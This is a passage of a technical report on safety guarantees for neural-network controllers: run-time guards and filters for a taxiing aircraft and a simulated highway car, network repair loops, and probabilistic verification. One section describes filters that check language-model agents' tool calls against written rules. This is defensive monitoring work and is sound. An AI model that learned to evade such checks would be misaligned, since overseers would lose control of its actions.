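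If an image matches a rule, the guard discards it and takes another. After a set number of failures in a row, ten in their model, the system aborts or switches to a safe mode. On a separate set of 11,108 images, 82.1% passed:

| | All images | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in position | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Average error in heading | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Position in the correct interval | 62.4% | 65.8% |
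| Heading in the correct interval | 70.0% | 76% |

The improvement was modest and uneven. When the aircraft was slightly to the right of the centre line, the share of correct position estimates fell from 65.8% to 62.8%.

The researchers then put these error rates into a model of the whole loop. The guard lowered the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far, though neither fell to zero. The probability of an abort was about one in a million over four steps. That figure assumes that every new image has the same 82.1% chance of passing, regardless of whether the previous one passed. But ten images of the same shadow, taken moments apart, might all fail.

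#### Monitors built from output assumptions

The weakest assumption on a perception network can also serve as a filter, since it tracks the aircraft's position from the network's estimates alone.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and the network wrongly estimates that it is heading left. The controller turns right, and the monitor records that the aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading further right. The next estimate must make the controller turn left. Only three of the nine possible estimates do, and the monitor aborts the run if it receives any of the other six.

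Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the error rates of one of their networks. From the centre line, about 29% of its estimates cause such a mistaken right turn, and about 26% of the estimates that follow lead to an abort. An abort therefore becomes almost certain on a long run.

The guard, by contrast, rarely aborts but lets some dangerous errors through.

### Delay, sensor error and states with no allowed output

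Cheng and colleagues point out that a car keeps moving while its network misses an object, so by the time a monitor detects the error, even full braking may be too late. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the monitor needs five of them to detect a missed obstacle. If the car travels 5 m in that time and needs another 10 m to brake to a stop, the monitor can't prevent a crash when the error begins less than 15 m from the obstacle.

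The filter also takes time to compute. If it needs 0.2 seconds, the car in the worked example will be 13.4 m from the obstacle when the command takes effect, and the smallest safe deceleration rises from 2 to 3 m/s². The filter must therefore check the state the car will be in when the command takes effect, rather than the state it measured.

To allow for sensor error, the filter must accept only outputs that are safe for every state consistent with the measurement. Suppose the car is 15.4 m from the obstacle and its sensor, accurate to within 2 m, reads 17.4 m. A projection filter that used this reading directly would return a braking rate of about 1.1 m/s², and the car would hit the obstacle even if it braked fully from then on. A filter that uses the shortest possible distance, 15.4 m, returns 2 m/s².

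This remedy gives little protection against larger errors if the filter and the controller rely on the same network, because one such error can make both fail. A separate sensor for the filter, such as a radar, is therefore valuable even if the controller doesn't need it.

Uncertainty can also leave the filter with no safe output. If a car can't detect whether an obstacle is on its left or its right, swerving either way might cause a crash, although swerving away from the obstacle would be safe if its position were known.

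If the system starts inside the safe region and behaves like its model, an allowed output always exists. In practice, a pedestrian can step into the road or the surface can turn out to be wet. Suppose the braking car suddenly finds itself 9 m from an obstacle at 10 m/s. Replacement still returns full braking, which reduces the speed at impact to about 3 m/s. A masking filter has removed every action and needs a default. The quadratic program has no solution, so engineers usually let it break the constraint by an amount *s* at a high cost K:

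minimise ‖u − u_net‖² + Ks², subject to: ∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≤ −γB(x) + s

If K is large enough, this also makes the car brake fully. The filter can then reduce the harm but no longer guarantee safety.

### Rule checks on language-model agents

Language-model agents act through tool calls, such as sending an email or running a program, and a filter can check each call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, conditions and a response. One rule asks the user to confirm any bank transfer to someone outside the family. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute a fixed action or make the model reconsider. In tests with a simulated robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For an agent that writes code, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run in response to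 risky instructions. A manual check found 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

Later systems add formal proofs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) comes with a proof that its checker applies the written policy correctly. In one benchmark, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without LEANGUARD and none with it. It can also search for a similar permitted call, much as a projection filter does. These guarantees concern the written rules, so *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reserves the word "certified" for enforcement relative to fixed conditions, or for a bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that, for rules about sequences of calls, the record of past calls matters as much as the language users write the rules in.

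Without a model of the environment, such a filter can guarantee that no call breaks a rule, but not that the permitted calls are safe. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec achieved full compliance with traffic rules in their driving scenarios, but one of its rules increases the car's safety distances when the vehicle in front is less than 10 m away. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, so this rule would take effect too late.

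## A complete case: a neural network driving on a highway

In 2025, the formal methods conference ABZ gave its participants a shared case study about a self-driving car on a simulated highway. The case study came with a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and several trained driving agents. Prebet and colleagues worked through the single-lane version, from a safety proof to a run-time filter.

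The controlled car follows another car and must never hit it. At each decision, a neural network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others. It outputs one number each for braking, idling (keeping the same speed) and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest number. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards speed and penalizes collisions.

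### When an action is safe

The safety condition compares where the two cars would stop if both braked now. Let x and v be the controlled car's position and speed, x_f and v_f those of the car in front, and L the length of a car. The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least b, and the car in front can brake at a rate of up to B, where b is no greater than B. The controlled car can still avoid a crash if it is not touching the other car and

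x + v²/(2b) + L < x_f + v_f²/(2B)

Comparing the stopping points is enough because, in this worst case, the car in front slows down at least as quickly as the car behind. Once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

The next decision may be up to T seconds away. If the car accelerates at rate a until then, it needs extra room for the distance it covers and for stopping from a higher speed, like the train in the CESAR example:

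(1 + a/b) × (vT + aT²/2)

For idling, a is zero and the extra room is vT.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with one second between decisions. The controlled car can count on braking at 4 m/s² and accelerates at 5 m/s², and the car in front can brake at 5 m/s². The controlled car needs 50 m to stop and the other needs 40 m, which gives these limits:

| Action | The gap between the cars must exceed |
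|---|---|
| Brake | 10 m |
| Idle | 30 m |
| Accelerate | 60.6 m |

Prebet and colleagues proved that a car obeying such limits never hits the car in front, however long the trip. In their model, the other car may change its acceleration at any moment, even between the controlled car's decisions. They also proved the case where the other car is behind, using the viewpoint of an observer moving at the speed limit. To this observer, a car accelerating to the speed limit appears to brake to a stop, so the same reasoning applies.

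### Connecting the proof to the network

The proof is about accelerations, but the network outputs three scores. Prebet and colleagues therefore added the scores to the model and proved that every behaviour of the extended model is also possible in the original. ModelPlex then produced a formula for checking individual decisions, and the researchers proved that a simpler version was equivalent under stated assumptions. The theorem prover took about three minutes to check all the proofs.

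They also inspected the simulator's settings and found that the supplied agents' actions did not match the specification. According to the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" reduced the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up. Similarly, "faster" could slow the car down.

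A proof about the specified actions does not apply to such agents, so Prebet and colleagues chose a setting in which each action sets the acceleration directly and trained a new network. But this setting expects a minimum and a maximum acceleration. If a user enters a list of all the intended accelerations, the simulator uses only the first two and fills in values between them.

### From 14,917 regions to simulated crashes

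The new network had two layers of 256 ReLUs. In a talk about the study, Prebet and colleagues report that it drove 1,000 simulated runs without a crash. They then checked it with NCubeV, which lists all the input regions where a network breaks a safety condition. For a road with two cars, NCubeV found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours.

In each region, the network chooses an action that the formula forbids. This does not always lead to a crash, because the formula accounts for an emergency stop that the car in front may never make. To find actual crashes, Prebet and colleagues started simulations from a representative input in each region. They found 538 crashes when the car in front drove in the simulator's default way and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes in the default setting, so the network's decisions were at fault in them.

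These figures are numbers of crashing runs, not crash rates. The runs began in states where the verifier had already found that the network would make an unsafe choice. The 1,000 crash-free runs began in states generated by the simulator, which seems to use only a small part of the range that the specification allows.

### Why the network did not learn to brake

Prebet and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the training conditions. The simulator controlled the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion. Cars controlled by this model rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond to an emergency stop. The simulator also gave the network's own car full braking power at all times, although the specification allows weaker braking.

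In a harder test of the network, the car in front performed emergency stops and the controlled car was limited to its weakest permitted braking. The controlled car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, even though a crash was avoidable from every starting state.

This test shows that the network could not handle emergency stops with weak brakes. Both conditions changed at once, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

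### The second network

For a second network, Prebet and colleagues changed several parts of the training at once. They started 80% of the runs in states from which the car could avoid a crash. At each step, there was a 15% chance that another car would begin an emergency stop and keep braking. They also assumed that the controlled car could always brake at 5 m/s². They reduced the network to two layers of 16 ReLUs to reduce the computation needed for verification.

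| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs with emergency stops | 996 | 0 |
| Cars considered in the verification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from the regions, default setting | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from the regions, emergency stops | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The sampled runs suggest a large improvement, although the second network's test was easier because its car could brake at full strength. However, simulations that started from counterexample regions produced far more crashes than before.

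Prebet and colleagues do not explain the increase. The two sets of counts are not directly comparable, because the second analysis included more cars and used different braking assumptions. Region counts are also a poor measure of danger, so these figures do not show that the second network is unsafe in a larger share of situations.

The difference between the two networks is still large. In the default setting, the number of crashes was 4% of the number of regions for the first network and 44% for the second. With emergency stops, the ratios were 24% and 79%. Training on more emergency stops eliminated crashes in the sampled runs, but the network still made thousands of dangerous decisions elsewhere.

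### Crashes that braking did not prevent

Even when the car braked, 181 of the second network's crashes in the default setting and 40 of those with emergency stops still happened. This seemed to contradict the proof, which guarantees that braking is safe in the states the verifier checked.

The cause was the simulator's use of *Euler's method*, which approximates motion by dividing time into short steps and treating speed as constant during each one. With steps of a tenth of a second, a simulator moves the braking car from the earlier examples at its old speed for the whole step and only then lowers the speed. The car therefore takes 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 10 m. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it takes 10.05 m. A car with just enough room to stop can therefore crash only in the simulation with longer steps.

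Prebet and colleagues call these cases *Euler crashes*. When they used finer steps, the crashes with braking disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network's own decisions remained. Spurious counterexamples usually come from a verifier's coarse model, but here the simulator was less accurate than the model in the proof. Engineers who treat a simulator as the final test of a counterexample could misdiagnose such cases.

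### Replacement and masking on the same network

Prebet and colleagues also tested whether a run-time filter could make the first network safe without retraining. They compared replacement, using VeriPhy with braking as the fallback, with masking, using Justified Speculative Control. Each result comes from 1,000 runs that started in states from which a crash was avoidable. Their talk gives the full comparison:

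| Setting | Measure | Network alone | Replacement | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Default | Runs that crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency stops | Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Emergency stops | Runs that crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

Both filters prevented every crash in the harder setting and tripled the reward. In the default setting, where the network did not crash even without a filter, replacement reduced the reward by about 5% because it protects against emergency stops that the car in front hardly ever makes. Masking did not reduce the reward in that setting.

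The filters also led to different driving. The car idled in 6.3% of time steps with masking and never with replacement. In the example with both cars at 20 m/s, suppose the gap is 40 m and the network prefers to accelerate. Acceleration is unsafe at that distance, so replacement makes the car brake, whereas masking lets it idle if the network ranks idling second.

The experiment used simplified versions of both filters. The replacement filter was a Python program without VeriPhy's proofs about machine code. The masking filter normally lifts the mask when behavior differs from the model, but the simulator differed so often that the filter would have been off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state was inside the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted range of speeds because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified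 limits. The proof applies to the model and not to the simulator, so the absence of crashes is only a test result.

### What the proof does not cover

The model has one lane and two cars, and a car in front never brakes harder than B. A car that hits another vehicle can stop much more suddenly, so when the verification included up to five cars, Prebet and colleagues assumed that each car ahead was slower than the one in front of it, so that those cars could avoid hitting one another. The guarantee does not cover lane changes or traffic in which this assumption is false. The checks of the networks included only cars in front, although the proof for the model also covers a car behind.

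The remaining problem is the *model gap*, the difference between the model in the proof and the system that runs. In this study, the two differed in what the actions meant, how strong the braking was and how motion was calculated. Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. They treated their model as correct because it followed the written specification, but acknowledge that in other projects the error may be in the model.

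### Other approaches to highway safety

*On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) studies how well a controlled car's safety withstands disturbances in several versions of a highway environment. It uses statistical model checking rather than a proof, simulating many runs to estimate how likely the system is to satisfy a property.

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues address the ABZ case study by keeping the supplied agents and adding a filter. The filter issues the "slower" command whenever the gap is no larger than the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published model. That distance allows for the car accelerating as hard as it can until its next decision. With the numbers in the earlier example, the filter would intervene at any gap up to 60.6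 m, even though idling is safe above 30 m.

Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove that the filter applies its rules correctly, such as always issuing "slower" when the gap is too small. Unlike the proof by Prebet and colleagues, their proof does not show that the car will stop in time. The supplied agents also use the target-speed setting, in which "slower" does not always make the car brake.

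They ran each combination of agent, filter and decision rate 50 times, for up to 100 simulated seconds per run. There were 210 crashes in 400 runs without a filter and one in 800 runs with a filter. However, 200 of the 210 crashes involved agents that the case study's developers had deliberately trained to crash. The ordinary single-lane agent never crashed, so its results mainly show how the filters affected performance. With one decision a second, they were:

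| Filter for the ordinary agent | Average distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | – |
| Assumes top speed and a stationary car in front | 0.08 km | 14.7% |
| Uses the current speeds | 0.89 km | 21.1% |
| Uses the current speeds and accelerates when the road is clear | 1.44 km | 40.3% |

The most cautious filter changed the fewest actions but nearly immobilised the car. The ordinary agent slows to a halt when it sees no car ahead, and the cautious filter left it with no car in view sooner. The filter was inactive in that situation, so it made no further changes. The last filter increased the distance because it corrected the agent's unnecessary slowness as well as its unsafe actions.

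Bombarda and colleagues also tested a three-lane road, with an added rule that moves the car into the lane to its right when no car is visible ahead there. The only crash with a filter happened on this road and involved an agent trained to crash. The car could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so it did not detect the nearest one in its own lane until it had overtaken a vehicle in another. Because it made only one decision a second, it then reacted too late. The researchers found no crashes at two decisions a second, including in 50 additional runs, but they caution that rare failures may still occur.

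## Checking the restricted system and measuring what the restriction costs

A restriction changes the commands the car follows and therefore the states it reaches, so it may remove the counterexample that prompted it but introduce other failures. In the braking example, exact perception prevented crashes at some distances and caused just as many at others. With emergency stops, the second highway network passed every sampled run, but thousands of the regions the verifier found still led to crashes.

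Engineers therefore have to do more than rerun the original failure, and how much they must repeat depends on the evidence they have. A proof based on an invariant covers every controller that stays inside the allowed output set, so it remains valid after the change. A filter enforces that condition at each step, but a retrained or repaired network needs another full verification. Simulation results don't carry over, because they describe the states the old system visited.

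The new check should also look for hazards that the original property did not cover. For example, the restricted braking car sometimes stops 14 m before the obstacle, where a driver behind may not expect it to stop.

### Does the repair loop end?

If verification finds another counterexample, the engineers repair the network again. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied whether this loop always ends. They write the repair problem as

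minimise J(θ), subject to: f(network(x; θ)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

θ stands for the network's weights and J for the loss of performance. X contains all the inputs the property covers, and f is negative when an output violates the property. Since X is infinite, each round solves an easier problem that includes only the counterexamples found so far. If the loop ends, the network is safe on all of X, and no small change to the weights would improve performance without violating the property.

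Whether it ends depends on the model, the input set and the verifier:

| Model | Input set | Counterexample the verifier returns | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Convex polytope | The worst violation | Always |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU | Box | The worst violation, at a corner | Always |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst violation | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst violation | Not always |
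| Any of these | Any | Any violation | Not always |

The first two results also require a linear limit on the output. The proofs work because the worst violation then lies at one of the input set's finitely many corners. In a deeper network, the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the set and can move after each repair. With unbounded inputs, the counterexamples and the weights can both grow forever. Boetius and colleagues show this with an unusual network and with a standard one in which the repair may change only one parameter.

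The braking car illustrates the last row. Suppose its controller outputs the reading minus the threshold, and each repair raises the threshold just enough to correct the latest counterexample. The threshold starts at 18 m and must reach 22 m. A verifier that looks for the worst violation returns the reading of 22 m, where the output is largest, and one repair is enough. A verifier that stops at the first violation might return 19 m, then 19.5 m, then 19.75 m, and so on. The threshold would approach 20 m without reaching it.

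Most available verifiers stop at the first violation. In a talk on their work, Boetius and colleagues report testing whether this matters in practice, and they saw no endless loops. Repair with such a verifier was faster than searching for the worst violation in 86% of cases for a network that recognises handwritten digits and in 97% for networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Searching for the worst violation usually took fewer rounds, but each round took longer. A quick falsifier saved more time on the digit network, though the final round still needs a verifier to prove that no violation remains.

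The theory also led to a better method for linear models. These models predict positions in a database index from a single number, so each property's input set has only two corners. Checking those two points replaces the search for counterexamples, and a standard solver can then find the best repair directly. With an allowed error of 100 places, this method succeeded for 72% of models, compared with 58% for an earlier repair tool and 30% for Ouroboros.

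The problem remains unsolved for neural networks with bounded inputs, the setting that matters most for vehicles, but engineers can still measure their progress. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes a training loop that searches for the strictest version of a property that the current network satisfies. If the output should exceed 0, for example, the verifier may first prove that it exceeds −5 and, after more training, that it exceeds −2. The loop uses the gap between the proven and required bounds to adjust the penalties for violations, and stops only once the verifier has proved every property.

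### Repair when safety depends on later steps

The condition f is easy to compute if safety depends on a single output. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, safety may depend on everything that happens after that output, so each check requires a simulation. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes replacing the simulation with a *safety critic*, a learned function that predicts the smallest safety margin in the rest of the run. Its prediction should be negative for every starting state that leads to a violation.

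The critic can also wrongly rate a known counterexample as safe, which leaves the repair with nothing to correct. Each round therefore first retrains the critic to rate the current counterexamples as unsafe, then changes the controller until the critic rates those starting states as safe.

This loop can also run forever. After the first repair, the critic learns from the new controller's failures and may no longer predict those of the original. The second repair can then restore the original controller, because the critic no longer rates it as unsafe, and the cycle repeats. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data. They had not tested the method in experiments. A verifier or falsifier still has to check the finished controller in the real simulation.

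### Putting a probability on the whole system

Some systems can't meet a property in every run because their perception network sometimes makes large errors, but engineers can still estimate how likely a violation is. Earlier work on TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing system, put the network's measured error rates into a model of the closed loop. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) refines this by measuring the error rates separately for each environment. The network put the aircraft's heading in the correct interval for 91.25% of images taken in bright light but only 53.87% of dark images.

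A *scenario* is a fixed number of time steps in one environment, such as 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario, the method computes two things:

- **b**, a list that gives the probability of a violation from each starting state
- **A**, a table that gives the probability of moving from each starting state to each safe final state

If **x** holds the probabilities of the starting states, the probability of a violation during two scenarios in a row is

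**x** · **b**₁ + **x** · **A**₁ · **b**₂

The first term covers violations in the first scenario, and the second covers runs that have no violation in the first scenario but have one in the second. Engineers compute **A** and **b** once per scenario and can then combine them in any order. For TaxiNet, this computation took 80 seconds in total.

Watson and colleagues calculated the highest possible probability of a violation if the aircraft starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time:

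| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Error rates from all images combined | 30.7% |

The combined rates overstate the danger in bright light tenfold and considerably understate it in the dark. In a second study, a simulated model racing car had a 33.8% probability of a violation with four left turns in a row, compared with 6.9% with four right turns. A developer could use these results to decide which part of the system to improve first.

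The method can also cover journeys of unknown length. Suppose a condition on the starting probabilities still holds after each scenario, given that no violation has occurred, and the chance of a violation in each scenario is at most ε. After *k* scenarios, the total chance is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For TaxiNet in bright light, Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 0.01. The bound is about 10% after ten scenarios and 63% after a hundred. If the light can change unpredictably, ε rises to 0.306 and the bound is 84% after five. These bounds can be much higher than the true probabilities.

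This approach suits restricted systems because it records error rates for each state. If engineers add a filter to the controller, they can add it to the model and recompute the result, even though the aircraft now visits some states more often. However, they need enough images from those states. The model also assumes that error rates depend only on the environment and a coarse description of the aircraft's position. Repeated errors from a single shadow would violate that assumption, as they would for TaxiNet's run-time guard. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the exact probabilities because the models are simplified.

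### Measures of cost

A car that never moves satisfies "never touch the obstacle", so engineers also have to measure what a restriction does to performance. Five measures are common:

- *Task reward* is the total score in a run, for example for speed and comfort.
- *Time to goal* is how long the system takes to finish its task.
- *Intervention rate* is the share of time steps in which a filter changes the output.
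- *Lost accuracy* is the drop in accuracy on inputs that the component handled well before the change.
- *Failure to make progress* is the share of runs in which the system stays safe but never finishes.

For the braking car, the natural measure is how far from the obstacle it stops. If the network reads 22 m at a true distance of 24 m, the restricted car brakes and stops 14 m short of the obstacle. With an exact reading, it would coast until it was 14 m away, brake there and stop 4 m short, so the error makes it stop 10 m farther from the obstacle.

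The loss is smaller in most runs. If starting distances are spread evenly from 20 to 40 m and reading errors from −2 to +2 m, the restricted car stops 7 m short on average. A car with exact readings and a 20 m threshold would average 5 m. The 2 m difference equals the largest error the engineers had to allow for, so a network accurate to within 1 m would halve it.

The intervention rate can't replace such a measure, because one intervention may cause a loss of 10 m and another no loss. On the highway, the filter that changed the fewest actions nearly immobilised the car. Reward can also be misleading if the unrestricted system often crashes, as in the highway tests with emergency stops, because the reward gained by preventing crashes can mask the performance lost to the filter.

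### Comparing replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 47 papers on filters with hard guarantees and compared the three designs on the same two tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated drone steady in random wind. The comparison used five learning algorithms, ten repetitions of each experiment and the same set of safe states for every filter.

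All three designs prevented every violation, including during training. Without a filter, the systems still violated the limits after their performance had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement had the highest average reward, ahead of projection and masking, and intervened less often than projection.

This differs from the highway study, where masking performed slightly better than replacement in ordinary traffic, but the designs also differed. The highway filter replaced every unsafe action with braking, while the main drone experiments used a random safe action. The drone's masking filter was also crude, because it represented the safe actions as a box centred on the full range of actions and so excluded some safe ones. The highway car had only three actions, so its filter could check each one.

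Other comparisons in the survey also give conflicting results. In one driving study, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another, agents using masking reached the goal less often, perhaps because they had only three actions to choose from. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites replacement as the best performer in the benchmark, but the benchmark covers only two small control tasks, which is weak evidence for choosing replacement for a car.

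### Training with the filter in place

If a filter is active during training, a learning system can explore without causing accidents. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small grid world where an agent can slip into lava. With filters that allowed a small risk, the agent earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Without a filter, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training.

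The drawback is that the agent may never learn to avoid the danger on its own. At 15.4 m, for example, the braking car must brake at 2 m/s² or more. A projection filter turns proposals of 0, 1 and 1.9 m/s² into the same command. All three therefore earn the same reward, so training does not favor 1.9 over 0. If someone later removes the filter, the network may still propose 0.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and compares two ways of training with a projection filter. In the first, the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the network, so the algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal affects the final command. For an unsafe proposal, that effect is often zero, so learning can stall. Markgraf and colleagues prove that,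 under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same for both. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the network.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. With a penalty of *c* per unit, a proposal of 0 m/s² would incur a penalty of 2*c* and one of 1.9 m/s² only 0.1*c*, so the network learns to propose values closer to the safe range. With suitable remedies, the second approach matched or outperformed the first in a range of tasks.

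In the drone experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, penalizing each intervention gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and projection. That reward was higher than the average reward without a filter. Training with a filter therefore does not necessarily make the network dependent on it, but engineers should check how often the filter still intervenes at the end of training.

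They also have to decide which action the algorithm should learn from after an intervention. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the part of the algorithm that predicts rewards on the action the system actually carried out. This seems sensible because the reward was for that action, but on the drone it helped only with projection and made replacement worse, possibly because some learning algorithms are designed for data that comes only from the network's own choices.

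### When the model of the vehicle is wrong

Every restriction in this report relies on a model of how the vehicle moves. An error in that model affects each guarantee differently:

| Guarantee | What remains true if the model is wrong |
|---|---|
| The network's outputs always lie in the allowed set | The outputs still do, but the set may contain dangerous ones |
| A filter blocks every unsafe output | The filter still applies its rule, but may act too late |
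| A fallback controller can always recover | It may fail from some states |
| The closed loop never violates the property | Only the statement about the model |
| A violation has at most a given probability | Only the statement about the model; the true probability may be higher |

On a wet road, where the braking car slows at only 4 m/s², the 22 m threshold is too low. With the same spread of starting distances and errors as before, about 8% of runs would end in a crash, at speeds of up to 4.5 m/s. Every command in those runs would pass a filter that assumes a dry road.

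One response is to prove safety for a range of behaviour. Engineers add a bounded disturbance to the model and require each action to be safe for every disturbance within the bound. Krasowski and colleagues call a model *conformant* if it covers everything the real system can do that matters for safety. Engineers can test conformance against recordings of the real system, but they can't learn how a car behaves on wet roads from recordings made on dry ones.

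Wider bounds also reduce performance. A threshold of 24.5 m keeps the braking car safe on both surfaces, but on a dry road the car stops an average of 9.5 m short instead of 7 m. Engineers can learn tighter bounds from data, though a statistical estimate may not support a hard guarantee. If they have no conformant model, they have to settle for a probabilistic guarantee or for penalties during training.

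Another response is to monitor the model while the system runs. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors compare each measurement with the model's prediction. Later work by Fulton and Platzer, which Krasowski and colleagues describe, starts with several models and guarantees safety as long as one of them is always correct.

A monitor needs measurements that can distinguish the models early enough. The braking car travels 10 m while stopping on a dry road and 12.5 m on a wet one. Since each distance reading can be wrong by 2 m, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 4 m. A dry stop can therefore measure as much as 14 m and a wet one as little as 8.5 m, so the camera alone often could not tell them apart. A speedometer could, because after one second of braking it would show 5 m/s on a dry road and 6 m/s on a wet one. By then the car has already started braking, so the monitor may be too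 late for this stop but can make the next one safer.

Monitors can also raise the alarm too often, which is why Prebet and colleagues left this check out of their highway tests.
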